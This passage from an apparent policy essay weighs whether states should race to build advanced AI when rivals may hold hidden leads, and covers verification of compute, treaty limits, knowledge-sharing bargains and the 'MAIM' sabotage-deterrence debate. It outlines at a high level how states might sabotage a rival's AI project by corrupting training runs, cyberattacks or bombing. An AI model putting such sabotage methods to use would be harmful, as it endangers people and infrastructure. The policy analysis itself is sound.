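Better defenses can pass the test at a low p because they add almost nothing to q or s. If they cost 0.5 and averted 15% of the loss, they would be worth buying at any p above about 3%, even without counting their use against criminals. It is reasonable to assume the worst when choosing precautions like these, because being wrong would mainly waste some money.

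Reserve capacity is a harder case. Suppose a government spends 1 on spare chips and races only if it finds a hidden lead. Because it starts late, racing then averts 30% of the loss instead of 40%. If p, the chance of a hidden lead, is 5%, this plan has an expected gain of about 0.3, while racing at once has an expected loss of 1.5. Waiting remains the better choice until p reaches about 19%. But the plan works only if evidence of the lead arrives in time. The rival also cannot easily tell chips held in reserve from chips about to start a training run.

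In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) mostly recommend preparation. The "worst" in their title is a crisis that catches Washington without a plan. They point out that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's strategy, although officials could have foreseen many of the forces behind them. They argue that nobody can know how AI will develop, so leaders should debate strategies with humility and be ready to change them. They want Washington to prepare for difficult tradeoffs and take practical steps now.

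Those steps are meant both to reduce risks and to "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness", so Chorev and Predd are not arguing for restraint. But a government can plan for a crisis without believing that China already has a secret lead. It could, for example, decide in advance whom to call and which data centers to protect if such a lead came to light.

The research organization RAND rehearses such decisions in its Day After AGI exercises. Participants play a US president's senior national security advisers and must recommend a response to a sudden AI crisis. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* explains that early practice matters because governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

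Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* sets five conditions for policies worth adopting under this much uncertainty. One is that they should have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates its own research. Another is that they should not put more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage. Faster frontier training seems to fail this condition, because it pressures everyone who is being careful.

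In a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman recommended that policymakers plan around a base case and then test the plan against more dangerous ones, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP. A planner might start from the best estimate of how far China lags in AI, then ask whether the plan would still work if China were hiding a more capable model. If it would not, the planner could add a defense or a reserve without reorganizing the whole plan around that possibility.

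A country can also compete without speeding up its frontier training. RAND (2026) distinguishes five national races in AI, including races to develop AGI, to gain military power from AI, and to adopt AI throughout the economy. RAND also argues that AI's value to a country depends on how much benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse. By that measure, a country could be the first to build a powerful model and still do badly.

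### What inspectors could establish

Even imperfect inspections can change the decision to race. Suppose a government puts the chance of a hidden lead at 25%, so that racing passes the test in the first example. Inspectors then look for a secret project. They would find a real one 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance of a hidden lead falls to

(0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.95) = 6.6%

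Racing then fails, because 6.6% is below the break-even point of about 9%. A pure worst-case planner would still race.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues examined which AI agreements countries could verify. They assumed that developers could split training among small data centers with little loss, that methods would improve quickly, and that countries would use AI for secret work they might still have to submit to checks. Assuming the worst makes sense here because, if these assumptions prove too gloomy, the result is a system of checks stricter than necessary.

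Even so, they concluded that countries could verify rules for AI work in data centers after a few years of serious effort, though not today. Satellites and spies cannot reliably show what a rival's chips are calculating, so the rival has to cooperate. Harack and colleagues describe a method that would protect its secrets:

1. Equipment in the rival's data center produces a short code for each piece of software and data the chips use. The code doesn't reveal the contents, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them.
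2. The rival later loads the original software and data into a neutral data center that both countries have built and secured.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the codes, then test whether the work followed the agreed rules.
4. The other country receives only the result.

Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce these codes. The alternative is to put new equipment on the data center's network. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design, build and install this equipment in as little as several months, but that it needs more research. Adding new features to the chips would take years, and the rival might suspect they were there to spy on it.

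This method covers only the computers that inspectors know about. Intelligence agencies would still have to look for hidden sites, though inspectors could make the search easier by accounting for most of the chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that tries to deal with this. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Countries would have to locate their chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. But a state that secretly linked 100 such clusters could do it in about 18 days if it lost no efficiency, so inspectors would still have to look for small sites.

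AI methods are harder to control than chips. The draft treaty would restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, and inspectors would enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers. A few researchers could keep a new method secret, though they would eventually need computers to test it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better methods could weaken their treaty and that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

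Inspectors also could not establish what a government will do next year. They might confirm that a data center trained no forbidden model this month, but its owner could then expel them and start training one. The expulsion would at least give the rival some warning.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A country that is behind has little reason to accept limits unless it gets something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, examines a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with civilian nuclear power.

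Sharing knowledge with the laggard would work better than paying it to stop racing. If the leader paid everything at the start, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. If the leader paid in installments, it could stop paying once the laggard could no longer catch up. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a reason to keep its side of the bargain. In the model, such a bargain can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

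When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. A leader far ahead doesn't need to offer anything, while a laggard close behind may prefer its chance of winning. A worst-case assumption could therefore prevent a deal that was possible. If American officials assumed that China had a hidden model as good as their own, they would think the gap was too small for a bargain, even if the true gap would have allowed one.

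The leader also has to decide which knowledge is safe to share. Harack and colleagues think countries could already verify some exchanges of knowledge about AI risks, if the sender accepted the risk of misuse. Before American and Chinese officials were due to discuss AI in September 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested that, as a modest start, they establish a way to define urgent safety concerns and share some AI research.

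### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (the same executive who claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s) propose a harsher way to stop a race. They think any country that tries to dominate the world with superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

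A country would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data center's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data center. Defending against all this would be very difficult. Putting a large data center underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and saboteurs could strike during construction.

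If the threat works, racing is no longer worthwhile. In the decision test, r falls toward zero because a project that rivals will disable cannot avert much of the loss. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat already exists and needs no treaty, although they want countries to make it more stable.

Each country must, however, see the other's progress well enough to know when to act. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. A country that watches chips and data centers can miss better methods, like those behind DeepSeek's R1. A breakthrough might also come too fast for anyone to detect and stop, and work spread over many laboratories is hard to follow. Spying to measure a rival's progress is also hard to distinguish from spying to steal its methods, so monitoring could make the conflict worse.

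Arnold gives examples of two possible errors. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and set off an attack. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and fail to act. Fear of the second error makes the first more likely. Each side may also decide to attack first, expecting that the other will attack if it thinks superintelligence is close.

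False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a rival is secretly close to superintelligence. Analysts would detect such a project 90% of the time, and would raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is only

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 27%

If two countries watched each other this way for five years and neither tried anything, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

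The decision test also applies to an attack. Suppose that sabotage would avert 80% of the loss and cost 0.5, but had a 30% chance of provoking retaliation just as bad as the loss. It would be worthwhile only if the chance that the project was real was above 38%. A single alarm raises that chance to only 27%, but a second alarm from an independent source would raise it to 87%. Waiting for the second alarm is sensible if there is time, but a country that expects a breakthrough within days may think it can't wait.

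Hendrycks and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They want inspections so that countries don't have to rely on spies alone, and data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also expect AI systems to help one day by checking a site and reporting only whether it follows the rules. Arnold objects that such tools may come too late. The better reply is that countries can start with limited sabotage. A false alarm that leads to a ruined training run is much less dangerous than one that leads to a missile strike, provided the victim doesn't retaliate heavily.

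In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney thinks even a rapid advance would probably take months or years, which would give China time to notice if the US were making one. He also argues that a threat can work without a clear threshold. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that sabotage would slow American AI by at least six months. He multiplies three estimates: a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would in that case carry out attacks damaging enough to cause the delay, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. These figures are personal judgments, but they suggest that a government shouldn't rely on the threat of sabotage to hold back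 a rival.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, rejects MAIM. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious moment to attack. He also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is wrong, because peace then depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on a constant threat to attack first.

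Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, keep up in AI and protect its society against AI-assisted attacks. This is closer to preparing than to racing, though trying to keep up could turn into a race if each side overestimated the other. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance would let one country dominate. If he is wrong, his plan gives a frightened government much less reason to wait.

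Mazarr's plan also conflicts with MAIM over how visible a data center should be to rivals. He suggests hiding and dispersing AI sites to protect them from attack, which would make it harder for a rival to see that nothing threatening was going on. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might want to avoid the strongest computer security, so that rivals could see into a project and disable it without bombs. But weaker security would also make the model easier to steal. Harack and colleagues' neutral data center could let a rival check the work without being able to copy or damage it, but it would have to be running before a crisis began.
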